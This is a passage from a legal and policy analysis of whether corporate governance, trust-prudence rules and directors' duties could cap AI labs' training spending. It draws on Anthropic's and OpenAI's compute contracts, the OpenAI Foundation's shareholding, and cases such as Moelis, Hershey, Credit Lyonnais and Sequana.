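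The larger obstacle is the lack of an agreed way to measure the risk. Banks have decades of data on which borrowers default, yet their risk weights are still sometimes wrong. Before 2008, US rules gave mortgages a weight of 50% but top-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%. A bank could therefore exchange its mortgages for top-rated securities backed by similar mortgages and hold 60% less of its own funds against them. Much of Citigroup's subprime exposure was in securities with the highest ratings. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, compared how large banks rated the same borrowers. It found that the differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. Regulators have since added a simpler minimum that ignores the weights.

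AI developers would disagree by much more than that. A director who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would cut the requirement for the unsafeguarded run from $100 billion to $10 billion. In banking, a public supervisor approves the method and can restrict dividends or close the bank. The evaluators now entering OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge a company's estimate but have no power to replace it with their own.

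### Where a company could write a ceiling

Suppose the hypothetical company's directors nevertheless agreed to cap training spending at $10 billion a year. How binding the cap was would depend on which document they put it in.

A board policy is the weakest place to put a spending limit, because a majority of directors can repeal it a month after adopting it. While it is in force, it still restrains managers, since a chief executive who exceeded the budget would be defying the board.

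A spending limit in a contract with an outsider is firmer than one the board sets, because the directors can't repeal it by themselves. Lenders often limit how much a borrower may spend on new equipment, but they do so to protect repayment, not to slow AI development, and they can waive the limit for a fee. Anthropic's lenders have looked for forms of security other than spending limits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the company's computing plans. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, and Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to support much of the chip financing if Anthropic stops paying.

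A company can also make an agreement with one of its stockholders, such as the OpenAI Foundation. Until recently, such an agreement risked conflicting with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of the company's business unless that law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

The leading case is about Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014, before it listed its shares, it promised its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would get his approval before making eighteen kinds of decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, and the Court of Chancery struck down the approval rights and some related terms in February 2024. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis On Procedure, Not Policy*, the court reasoned that a private stockholder agreement could not limit the board's management power in this way.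 A spending ceiling that only one stockholder could lift would have looked vulnerable for the same reason.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on 20 January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The pension fund had argued that the terms were void, meaning that they never had legal force and could be challenged at any time. The court held that they were at most voidable, meaning that they stand unless somebody challenges them in time, because the company could have validly adopted the same terms by amending its certificate (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026). The period for a challenge began in 2014, so the fund was years too late. The court expressly declined to decide whether the terms violated section 141(a), according to Governance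 Intelligence.

Delaware's legislature had already dealt with most of that question in 2024, when it added section 122(18), which lets a company agree with stockholders to restrict its own actions or to seek their approval first. The agreement can include only terms that the certificate could lawfully contain. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* describes the change as not retroactive, while Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* says it covers older agreements but not lawsuits that were already pending or finished. The difference doesn't matter for a ceiling that a company adopts now.

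OpenAI's business could therefore promise the Foundation not to exceed a training budget without the Foundation's consent. The promise would be enforceable, but the two could agree to cancel it. Because their boards overlap heavily, mostly the same people would decide for both.

The most secure place for a spending ceiling is the certificate of incorporation, where OpenAI has already put its rule that safety decisions be based only on its mission. The certificate could require more than the usual board and stockholder votes to remove the ceiling, such as a larger majority or the consent of an independent body. A group with enough votes could still remove it, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters.

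Firmness also has a drawback, because a certificate would have to define training spending in terms that still worked ten years later, and a bad definition would be hard to change. If a board discovered in an emergency that the ceiling also blocked safety research, it might need weeks to fix the problem. Since nobody yet knows how to set the ceiling, a stockholder agreement that an independent stockholder could relax quickly is probably the better choice.

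### The computing contracts already signed

Anthropic has signed contracts that commit it to spend more. A draft prospectus in September listed commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Press tallies of the public filing in October reached about $800 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) says that one of them, $807 billion, mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. On 10 November the company put the total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest extending through 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

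These totals aren't directly comparable, but some individual contracts are. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum payment to Google was $111.1 billion in the September draft, $114.5 billion in October and about $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November. Amodei had published his call to slow frontier AI development on 12 September. The contracts don't strictly contradict that call, since Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers, but they don't appear to be preparation for a smaller company.

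Tom's Hardware collected the terms in the October filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google and others, for chips delivered in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
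| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for Microsoft's serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time; otherwise only if Lambda fails to perform |
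| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum spending commitments. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed $110 billion at Amazon by April 2036, it must pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Using fewer chips would save Anthropic money only if it would otherwise spend more than the minimum.

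### How far a board could still cut

The SpaceXAI contract, about 15% of the October total, is the only one Anthropic's board can choose to leave. About two-thirds of the total is in contracts that Anthropic can leave only in narrow circumstances, mostly if a supplier fails. The terms of the rest aren't public.

The board has more room to cut computing costs in the next few years than those shares suggest. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest computing deals with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceXAI accounts for about $37 billion of that, because its contract is short and costs $3.1 billion a month. If the board gave notice on that contract at the end of March 2027, it could cut more than a third of the annual cost by the summer. SpaceXAI, a rival AI company, could also end the contract on the same notice,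 which gives it some power to reduce Anthropic's computing supply.

The contracts also commit Anthropic to pay for computing power, but no disclosed term requires it to train stronger models. A ceiling on the share of computing power used for training would therefore be compatible with the contracts, since the board could keep every chip and give more of them to customers. This might raise revenue for a while. Anthropic reports that demand exceeds its supply, and in the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue while spending $2.4 billion on the computing that served paying customers.

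The difficulty comes later, if customers leave for rivals whose models have kept improving. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). That is still less than the $103 billion a year that five contracts will eventually cost. However, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash and credit in September, about twice what falls due in the year to September 2027. The board could afford a pause of several months, but keeping training low for years would be a serious financial gamble.

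Some of the financing makes that gamble worse. Anthropic may pay Broadcom part of the lease costs in notes that convert into shares. According to UA.News, their interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom may then convert the notes at a discount. Amazon will release up to $15 billion of financing in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Slowing down could therefore raise a company's borrowing costs and reduce the financing it receives.

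Anthropic's board could keep more freedom to stop by renting chips for short periods, but the company would have to pay extra for this every quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The extra cost helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

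Existing contracts can change what a conscientious board should do. Suppose the invented company already owes $3 billion for the chips in its training run and has no other use for them. The run's expected profit of $4 billion already accounts for that cost, but refusing to train now loses $3 billion instead of breaking even. Training with the safeguards also loses $3 billion after subtracting the expected harm, so it ties with rejecting the run, which was clearly the best choice without the debt. If the company owed $5 billion, training with the safeguards would be better than stopping, even for directors who fully counted the harm to outsiders.

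A ceiling would therefore limit spending mainly when the board signs contracts for computing power, a year or more before any training run. If the ceiling applied only to finished plans for a run, the company would already have committed much of the money by then.

OpenAI's plans are at least as large, but outsiders know much less about their terms. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The figures suggest that OpenAI could still revise part of the larger sum, though they cover different periods and so don't prove a cut. Its partners SoftBank, Oracle and MGX are expected to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme. A prospectus would show how much OpenAI must pay regardless of use. However,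 WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman has put off the company's listing until 2027, citing safety concerns.

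## The prudence rules for trustees and charities

For almost two centuries, American trust law has required trustees, who hold property for someone else's benefit, to invest it as a prudent person would. The law limits the risks they may take, mostly without numerical caps. Some labs say they develop AI for humanity's benefit, so the same duty might seem to limit how much they invest in more capable models.

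### From the prudent man to the prudent investor

John McLean, who died in 1823, left $50,000 in trust. His trustees, Jonathan and Francis Amory, were to pay the income to his widow for life. After her death, Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital would share the fund. The trustees invested it in shares of manufacturing and insurance companies. When the fund lost value, the college and the hospital tried to make the surviving trustee cover the loss, arguing that such shares put the original sum at risk.

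In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Judge Putnam rejected the claim. He pointed out that banks fail, governments lose their credit and land titles turn out to be faulty, so "do what you will, the capital is at hazard". He held that a trustee must act faithfully and invest as prudent people do when they place their own money for the long term. He would have held the Amorys liable only for gross neglect or wilful mismanagement.

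He also described choices a trustee could not defend. One was buying shares in a company that paid high dividends but would have to close around the time the widow was likely to die, leaving nothing for the college and the hospital. Another was betting the fund on lotteries, even if McLean had been a lucky gambler himself.

According to Begleiter's *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, the basic rule changed little until 1990. But before then, trust law came to ban whole types of investment, such as new ventures, and some states listed approved ones. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law, removed these categories, and 43 jurisdictions had adopted it by 2006. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reproduces the model law with its drafters' comments.

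Under the 1994 act, a trustee owes the duty of prudence to the trust's beneficiaries, and a court judges each investment in the context of the whole portfolio. An investment that would be reckless by itself can be sensible as a small part of a larger fund, so a trustee may buy some shares in a risky AI startup.

The right level of risk depends on the trust's purpose. In the drafters' example, a trustee supporting an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one accumulating money for a young heir to a great fortune.

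Trustees must also diversify, unless special circumstances mean the trust's purposes are better served otherwise. Investors expect a higher return from a startup than from a mature company, but putting everything into one industry adds risk without raising the expected return. During the 1973 Arab oil embargo, shares in international oil companies fell while shares in domestic producers and coal companies rose. A trustee who owned all three kinds lost less than one who owned only the international companies. The drafters accept that a family's wish to keep its own business can sometimes justify an exception.

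Courts judge a trustee's decision by the circumstances at the time and compare it with what other trustees in a similar position would do, so a breach often consists of reaching a decision carelessly. In a California case that the drafters cite, trustees lent money against undeveloped land without having it appraised and relied on unaudited accounts. The court held them liable for the losses.

### Charities, foundations and pension funds

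NCCUSL's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), or UPMIFA, applies nearly the same rules to charities that are corporations. NCCUSL is a body of lawyers the states appoint to draft model laws. Forty-nine states have adopted UPMIFA, according to the law firm MSK's *Understanding UPMIFA*.

Under UPMIFA, a charity's directors, and the staff and advisers who invest for it, must serve the charity's purposes and respect its donors' written wishes. They must make a reasonable effort to check the facts, keep costs reasonable and consider whether an asset has special value to the charity's work. They must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep property the charity receives. A board that accepted a huge gift of shares and never discussed whether to sell any would be in breach, even if the share price rose.

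UPMIFA's drafters considered this standard consistent with the business judgment rule as courts apply it to charities. The act therefore gives directors more factors to consider but probably doesn't make them much more likely to lose in court. Kansas weakened the standard further by removing the duty of people with special investment skills to use those skills. Its drafters feared the duty would discourage volunteers from joining charity boards.

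An optional rule in UPMIFA presumes that a charity is acting imprudently if it spends more than 7% of an endowment in a year. The rule is meant to make gifts last, so it restrains charitable spending and wouldn't affect a company's training budget. Donors can set much tighter terms. If someone gives a charity money under a written agreement to use it only for safety research, the charity can't spend it on making models more capable. Even a fundraising letter can create such a restriction. These restrictions limit capability investment, but they cover only the money given on those terms, and not money from investors who buy shares in a lab.

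Federal tax law adds a penalty for private foundations, which are charities that typically get their money from one family or company. Under *26 USC 4944*, a foundation that makes an investment that jeopardizes its charitable purposes owes a tax of 10% of the amount invested for each year the problem lasts. A manager who knowingly takes part also owes a tax. If a foundation recklessly put $100 million into the invented company, it would owe $10 million a year.

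Under the Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4944-1 Initial Taxes*, a private foundation's investment passes if its managers used "ordinary business care and prudence" in providing for the foundation's financial needs. No type of investment fails automatically, but the IRS's *Private foundation* lists six that receive close scrutiny, including short selling and trading on borrowed money. The rule is meant to keep the foundation from running out of money for its work, so an investment that was safe for the foundation but dangerous to the public would pass.

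Pension law is stricter. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires people who manage a pension plan to act solely for its members, with the skill of someone "familiar with such matters". Lawyers call this the prudent expert standard. A manager who accepts a worse return to support an unrelated cause violates the Act. In 1994 the Department of Labor reminded managers that they may not put other objectives ahead of members' retirement income.

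A pension manager could turn down shares in an AI company because they are too risky for retirees, or because a disaster would damage everything else the plan owns. But she couldn't turn down a good investment simply because she wanted AI to develop more slowly. Her duty also governs only what the plan buys, so the company would still be free to raise the money elsewhere.

### The argument for applying prudence to a lab

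One could try to extend these rules to AI in four steps:

1. A lab with a charitable or public mission holds its money, computing power and staff for other people's benefit.
2. Anyone who holds resources for others must not stake them imprudently.
3. A race to build more capable models is an imprudent stake.
4. The duty of prudence therefore limits what such a lab may spend on the race.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity and holds its assets for others, but UPMIFA does not cover the training budgets of OpenAI Group or Anthropic. The act applies only to organisations that exist exclusively for charitable purposes, and NCCUSL explicitly excluded entities with a business purpose. Both companies are public benefit corporations whose directors must also consider stockholders' financial interests. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but they do not hold a fund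 that pays for training.

Even a charity's own spending on AI might fall outside the prudence rules, because UPMIFA doesn't apply to assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its work. NCCUSL's example is a university that buys land next to its campus for a dormitory, at a price that might be foolish for a property investor. Chips that a nonprofit lab buys to train models seem to serve its work in much the same way. The tax on private foundations has a similar exception, in the Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, for investments made mainly for a charitable purpose and not to any significant degree to make money.

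This is a problem for the argument, because the more sincerely a lab treats building AI as its mission, the less the investment rules apply to its spending on that work. If OpenAI had remained a pure nonprofit, those rules would probably never have governed its training budget. Its directors would still have had a separate duty to advance the charity's purpose, but courts give directors wide discretion over how to do that.

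It is right that people must not stake other people's resources imprudently, but this principle protects only the fund and its beneficiaries. Suppose a charity's entire wealth is a one-fifth stake in the invented company, and the stake is worth $100 billion. The charity's share of the expected profit from the training run is $0.8 billion without the safeguards and $0.4 billion with them. Without the safeguards, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything in a disaster gives it an expected loss of $0.1 billion. With them, the expected loss is $0.05 billion. The fund's expected net gain is therefore $0.7 billion without the safeguards and $0.35 billion with them. A manager who looked only at the fund would want the company to skip the safeguards.

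A trustee who sacrificed that money to protect strangers could even be in breach. The 1994 drafters wrote that no form of "social investing" is consistent with the duty of loyalty if it sacrifices the beneficiaries' interests. The law of prudence would favour the more dangerous choice for an ordinary family trust that held the same shares.

It is also hard to show that joining a capability race is legally imprudent. Both model acts allow high risk when it suits the purpose, and a lab would argue that its purpose requires some risk. A court would then compare the lab's conduct with that of others in a similar position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep training stronger models, so each would look normal beside the others.

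Lawyers for the other side could answer that the standard is what prudent people do, not what typical people do. Putnam would have rejected lotteries however many people played them. That answer seems right, but the judge would then have to decide what a prudent developer of AGI would spend, without an accepted example. In an ordinary trust case, the judge can hear from professional trustees who don't gain from the disputed investment.

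In the invented case, prudence would still require directors who owed this duty to make a reasonable effort to verify the staff's estimate of 1 in 1,000, perhaps by paying for an outside review. The Californian trustees should likewise have had the land appraised. Directors who commissioned the review, read it and approved the run anyway would probably have met the standard.

### When the beneficiary is everyone

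The calculation for the $100 billion fund left out harm to bystanders. OpenAI's nonprofit has a good reason to include it, because Delaware's attorney general identified the nonprofit's beneficiaries as all of humanity, which includes anyone a disaster would hurt. Its directors would have to count the full $10 billion of expected harm from the run without safeguards, which is more than twice the expected profit.

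Trust law also helps in judging how much risk such a beneficiary can bear. The 1994 act requires trustees to consider the beneficiaries' other resources. A rich heir can afford to lose one trust fund, but humanity, like the widow, has nothing else to live on if it suffers a large enough catastrophe. Diversification wouldn't help much, since a global disaster would damage most investments at once. Putnam's company with the high dividends is also a fair warning against taking large benefits now at the expense of people who come later.

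This answers the objection about strangers, but another arises when beneficiaries have opposing interests. Humanity includes sick people who might die waiting for a treatment that a stronger model could have found. In a private trust, a duty of impartiality requires the trustee to respect each beneficiary's interests, such as the widow's need for income and the hospital's wish to preserve the capital. NCCUSL left that duty out of UPMIFA because the people a charity serves don't have the enforceable rights of a private trust's beneficiaries. The directors of a charity for all of humanity therefore face an extreme version of this conflict without the rule that trustees use to manage it.

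One of OpenAI's commitments to California also complicates the idea that everyone is the beneficiary. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit has to hold its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. This probably doesn't limit the mission to one state, since Californians are part of humanity, but it shows that the agreements define OpenAI's beneficiaries loosely.

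The prudence rules for investment funds would not cover a training budget even if the class of beneficiaries were broader. Prudence is a more promising argument under the charity's duty to its purpose, where OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions already directs the board's attention to the public. A director could argue that trustees must match risk to the losses their beneficiaries can bear, and that a board acting for humanity should do no less. That is a good argument to make to a board, but no court appears to have turned it into a limit on AI spending.

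### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

The prudence rules apply much more directly to the OpenAI Foundation's assets. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation held 26% when the restructuring closed in October 2025, then worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth $221.5 billion at that valuation, but if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole $122 billion, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

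An ordinary charity with as much of its wealth in one company as the OpenAI Foundation has in OpenAI would need a good reason not to sell some of its stake. If OpenAI's value halved, the Foundation would lose about $100 billion, or about $50 billion if it had already moved half the money into investments that held their value.

The Foundation has held its shares since the October 2025 restructuring. Trust lawyers once treated a year as the usual time limit for disposing of unsuitable investments, though newer guidance sets no fixed period. Waiting to sell is easy to defend for now, because OpenAI isn't listed and selling tens of billions of dollars of its shares privately could be slow and expensive, but it would be harder to defend after a listing.

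The federal tax on jeopardizing investments applies only to private foundations, and the Foundation probably isn't one. The Foundation said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain objects that this is under 1% of the stake, well below the 5% that a private foundation would have to spend. The comparison implies that the Foundation isn't a private foundation.

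The Foundation could apparently sell many of its ordinary shares in OpenAI and keep its power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which comes from a separate class of shares called Class N. The usual objection to selling is that the Foundation would lose control of OpenAI. Control could well count as "special circumstances" under UPMIFA, since the charity uses it to protect its mission. But the Class N shares look like an asset held for that mission, while the ordinary shares look more like an investment that pays for grants.

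Selling shares might still weaken the Foundation's position. The restructuring agreements give it the "sole" power to appoint directors but do not use that word for its power to remove them, so other stockholders may also be able to remove directors. If the Foundation's ordinary shares carry votes on this, a large block would help it protect a director who had angered investors. OpenAI could also rearrange its share classes when it lists, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers would survive.

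Keeping the shares also creates a safety problem that gets less attention. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a release and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times what it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants. The directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, but curing diseases is one of the Foundation's grant areas. A director could sincerely argue that losing $20 billion of future medical grants harms the mission. Financial considerations, which the rule was meant to exclude, would then affect safety decisions through the Foundation's endowment.

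Diversifying would reduce this problem and could reverse the incentive. Suppose the charity in the invented case sold its fifth of the company and spread the $100 billion across every business in the world. It would then be better off if the company didn't train the model, as long as the expected harm fell on those businesses. A Foundation that kept its Class N shares and sold most of the others might therefore be a better check on OpenAI than one that kept everything.

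### The Hershey dispute

The Hershey Trust, a charity in Pennsylvania, faced a harder version of this choice in 2002. It managed the endowment of a school for disadvantaged children that the founder of the Hershey chocolate company had set up. More than half of the endowment was in Hershey shares, which carried about three-quarters of the company's votes. The trustees decided to diversify by selling the company.

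Selling was the textbook choice for the school's money. But residents and workers in the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories. The state's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and a local judge temporarily blocked it. That September the trustees turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and gave up the plan. Pennsylvania then changed its law so that trustees in this position must consider the company's economic importance to the local community.

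The case gives some support to the idea that a charity's managers can't consider only the fund, since most of the people the attorney general wanted to protect were not the school's pupils. But it doesn't show that prudence can restrain a company, because the court kept Hershey under the trust's control without considering how much the company should spend on making chocolate. The trustees also couldn't sell most of their shares and keep control. The OpenAI Foundation seems able to do this, so it has a weaker excuse for not diversifying.

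California and Delaware would probably get a chance to object if the Foundation gave up control. The Foundation must give their attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or any reduction in its Class N rights. An ordinary sale of some of its other shares doesn't appear to require notice.

The prudence rules would restrict the Foundation most clearly if it put more charitable money into OpenAI. To keep a 26% share in the March 2026 fundraising, it would have had to buy about $32 billion of new shares. The Foundation would then have been using charitable money to fund capabilities at a company that already made up most of its wealth, and its directors would have needed an unusually strong reason to do that.

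Giving shares away for the company's benefit would be even harder to justify. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't ruled out using the Foundation's shares for this. If it did, the Foundation would lose roughly a fifth of its holding, while OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing.

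## Duties to weigh risks that fall on others

The prudence rules protect a fund and its beneficiaries, so they can favour a gamble in which strangers bear most of the loss. Other parts of the law require decision-makers to count losses to others, and the invented case shows why such a requirement might be needed.

Shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts, so the invented company's shareholders can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth. After subtracting their own expected loss in a disaster, they expect to gain $3.5 billion from the run without safeguards and $1.75 billion with them. They would therefore rather skip the safeguards, even though using them would reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $5 billion.

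### Directors of a nearly insolvent company

The same incentive can harm lenders. Allen (1991) gives the best-known illustration in a footnote in *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland, N.V. v. Pathe Communications Corporation*, a dispute over the film studio MGM. Giancarlo Parretti, a financier, bought MGM in November 1990, mostly with borrowed money, and within five months its unpaid suppliers forced it into bankruptcy court. His bank lent the studio more on the condition that Alan Ladd, a film executive, run it. Parretti then accused Ladd of disloyalty for not rushing sales of MGM's assets that would have helped Parretti repay the bank and regain control.

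Allen, who later decided *Caremark*, rejected the accusation. He held that when a company is "in the vicinity of insolvency", its board owes its duty to the whole enterprise and isn't merely the stockholders' agent.

The footnote explains why this matters. Allen imagines a solvent company whose only asset is a court judgment for $51 million, which the losing side has appealed. The company owes its bondholders $12 million. They get paid first, and the stockholders keep whatever is left:

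| Result of the appeal | Chance | Company receives | Bondholders get | Stockholders get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment upheld | 25% | $51 million | $12 million | $39 million |
| Judgment reduced | 70% | $4 million | $4 million | 0 |
| Judgment reversed | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | $15.55 million | $5.8 million | $9.75 million |

Now the other side offers $17.5 million to settle. The company as a whole should accept, because the appeal is worth only $15.55 million on average. But the settlement would leave the stockholders with $5.5 million, while the appeal is worth $9.75 million to them on average. So they would rather appeal, since they keep nearly everything from a win and the bondholders bear most of the loss.

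Directors would do no better to follow the bondholders, who would accept $12.5 million because it repays them in full, even though it leaves the stockholders with almost nothing. Allen concluded that directors should take the best offer above $15.55 million and refuse anything below it, whichever group objects.

The AI company's shareholders are in much the same position as Allen's stockholders. A board that added up everyone's gains and losses, as Allen recommends, would reject the training run. But Allen was adding up the interests of people who already had a stake in the company, whereas the bystanders in the invented case would have no claim on it until the disaster injured them.

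Later courts gave creditors less than Allen's language seemed to offer. ABI's *Is the Tide Turning on D&O Claims* reports that one court read his decision as only allowing directors to take less risk on the stockholders' behalf when insolvency is near. The Delaware Supreme Court then settled the question in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation, Inc. v. Gheewalla*, in an opinion by Holland (2007). A nonprofit had agreed to let Clearwire, a wireless internet company, acquire rights to its radio licences. Clearwire ran out of money, and the nonprofit sued three of Clearwire's directors, arguing that they owed duties to creditors once the company was insolvent or close to it.

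Holland held that when a company is near insolvency, "the focus for Delaware directors does not change", and they must still use their business judgment for the benefit of the stockholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on its behalf, but they can never sue for breach of a fiduciary duty owed directly to themselves.

One of his main reasons was that creditors have other protection, including their contracts and the laws on fraud and bankruptcy. A lender to the invented company could charge more interest or forbid dangerous training runs in the loan agreement. A bystander has no agreement with the company, so this argument against a new duty doesn't apply to her. That gives her a better moral claim than a lender, but a court that refused to create this duty for a company's own creditors seems unlikely to create one for the public.

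British law gives creditors somewhat more protection. In *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered a €135 million dividend that a company called AWA paid to its only shareholder in 2009. AWA was solvent then, but the size of its long-term pollution liabilities and the value of its insurance were uncertain. It went into insolvency proceedings almost ten years later.

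The court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or bordering on it, or once insolvency proceedings are probable. The worse the company's finances get, the more weight their interests should receive. But a real risk of insolvency at some later date does not trigger the duty, so AWA's directors had not breached it.

AWA is a close parallel because the hypothetical company also faces an uncertain liability that could bankrupt it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per run is far from probable, and the company would have to carry out 693 such runs before a disaster became more likely than not. An indebted company's accounts usually show some sign that it is approaching insolvency, but an AI company could have record profits on the day of a disaster. British directors must give creditors' interests more weight as insolvency gets closer. A similar sliding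 duty is attractive for AI, but it would need a different trigger, such as a dangerous test result.

### A duty to the public for directors of large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to control banks' risk-taking partly by tying managers' rewards more closely to investors' long-term interests. In *Misalignment* (2016), Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, argues that this can't be enough, because investors themselves can gain on average from a gamble that would badly damage the economy. He proposes that directors of systemically important financial firms, whose failure could bring down others, owe the public a duty not to take excessive risks of this kind, even while their firms are solvent.

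His test compares two numbers:

- Value to investors = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of failure × loss)
- Cost to the public = chance of failure × chance that the failure bankrupts the firm × harm to the economy

A board may go ahead if the value to investors "considerably exceeds" the cost to the public. In Schwarcz's example, a bank's project has an 80% chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20% chance of losing them $20 million, so its expected value to them is $36 million. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the bank fails too, which would cost the public $500 million. The expected public cost is therefore $10 million, and the board may proceed. If the bank's failure would instead cost $1.5 billion, the expected public cost rises to $30 million, and the project may be excessive because its value to investors exceeds that cost by only $6 million.

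Applying this test to the invented case requires dropping the bankruptcy step, because the model would harm the public directly. The run without safeguards is worth $3.5 billion to investors and costs the public $10 billion; with safeguards, the figures are $1.75 billion and $5 billion. Both runs fail the test, so the board may not train the model. Delaware's public benefit statute requires directors to consider outsiders but does not specify how much weight to give their losses, whereas Schwarcz counts those losses in full and adds a margin of safety.

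The test has a gap, because a project can pass even when a safer version is available. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and the safeguards cost only $100 million. They would clearly be worth buying, since they would avert $500 million of expected harm. But the run without them is worth $3.95 billion to investors and costs the public $1 billion, so the board could probably skip them and still pass the test.

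Banks and AI developers also do harm in different ways. Schwarcz's formula covers only the harm a project does to the public by failing. He mentions a further term for projects that succeed, but leaves it out because success is unlikely to bankrupt a bank. With AI, success may be the larger danger. A model could turn out more capable than anyone expected and sell extremely well, and someone could then use it to shut down a power grid. An AI version of the test would need to include the term for success.

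The most serious difficulty is estimating the numbers. Schwarcz would have managers estimate the odds and the profits, while the government estimates what the firm's failure would cost the public. Regulators can draw on some experience from finance. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default, analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated that its failure would cost its larger bank creditors $500 million to $700 million each. Nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters. The invented company's own managers would also supply the 1 in 1,000 estimate, and they profit if the board accepts a lower number. Schwarcz writes that as a director he routinely felt pressure from colleagues to favour profit over caution.

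John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon, two other law professors, reach a similar conclusion by starting from shareholders' own interests. Most of a big bank's shareholders own shares in many other companies, which lose value in a financial crisis. Directors who do what is best for the bank alone can therefore make its own shareholders poorer. Armour and Gordon would make directors liable for systemic harm and have a board risk committee review the dangers. Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected a related argument from a Meta stockholder in 2024, so the change would probably need legislation. Armour and Gordon expect that companies might incorporate elsewhere if one state adopted such a rule, and suggest a federal law could be needed. AI companies can move too, as xAI's choice of Nevada suggests.

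Schwarcz (2016), in *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest*, acknowledges the usual objection to such duties, that profit-seeking companies create jobs and other benefits that outweigh the harm they do. Lawmakers can ban or regulate particular harms and leave directors to run their companies. This argument is good where the harm is familiar, because a limit on factory emissions is much easier to follow than an instruction to weigh the public's interests. But regulators can write such a rule only when they know which conduct to restrict, and frontier AI developers usually learn about a new danger before regulators do.

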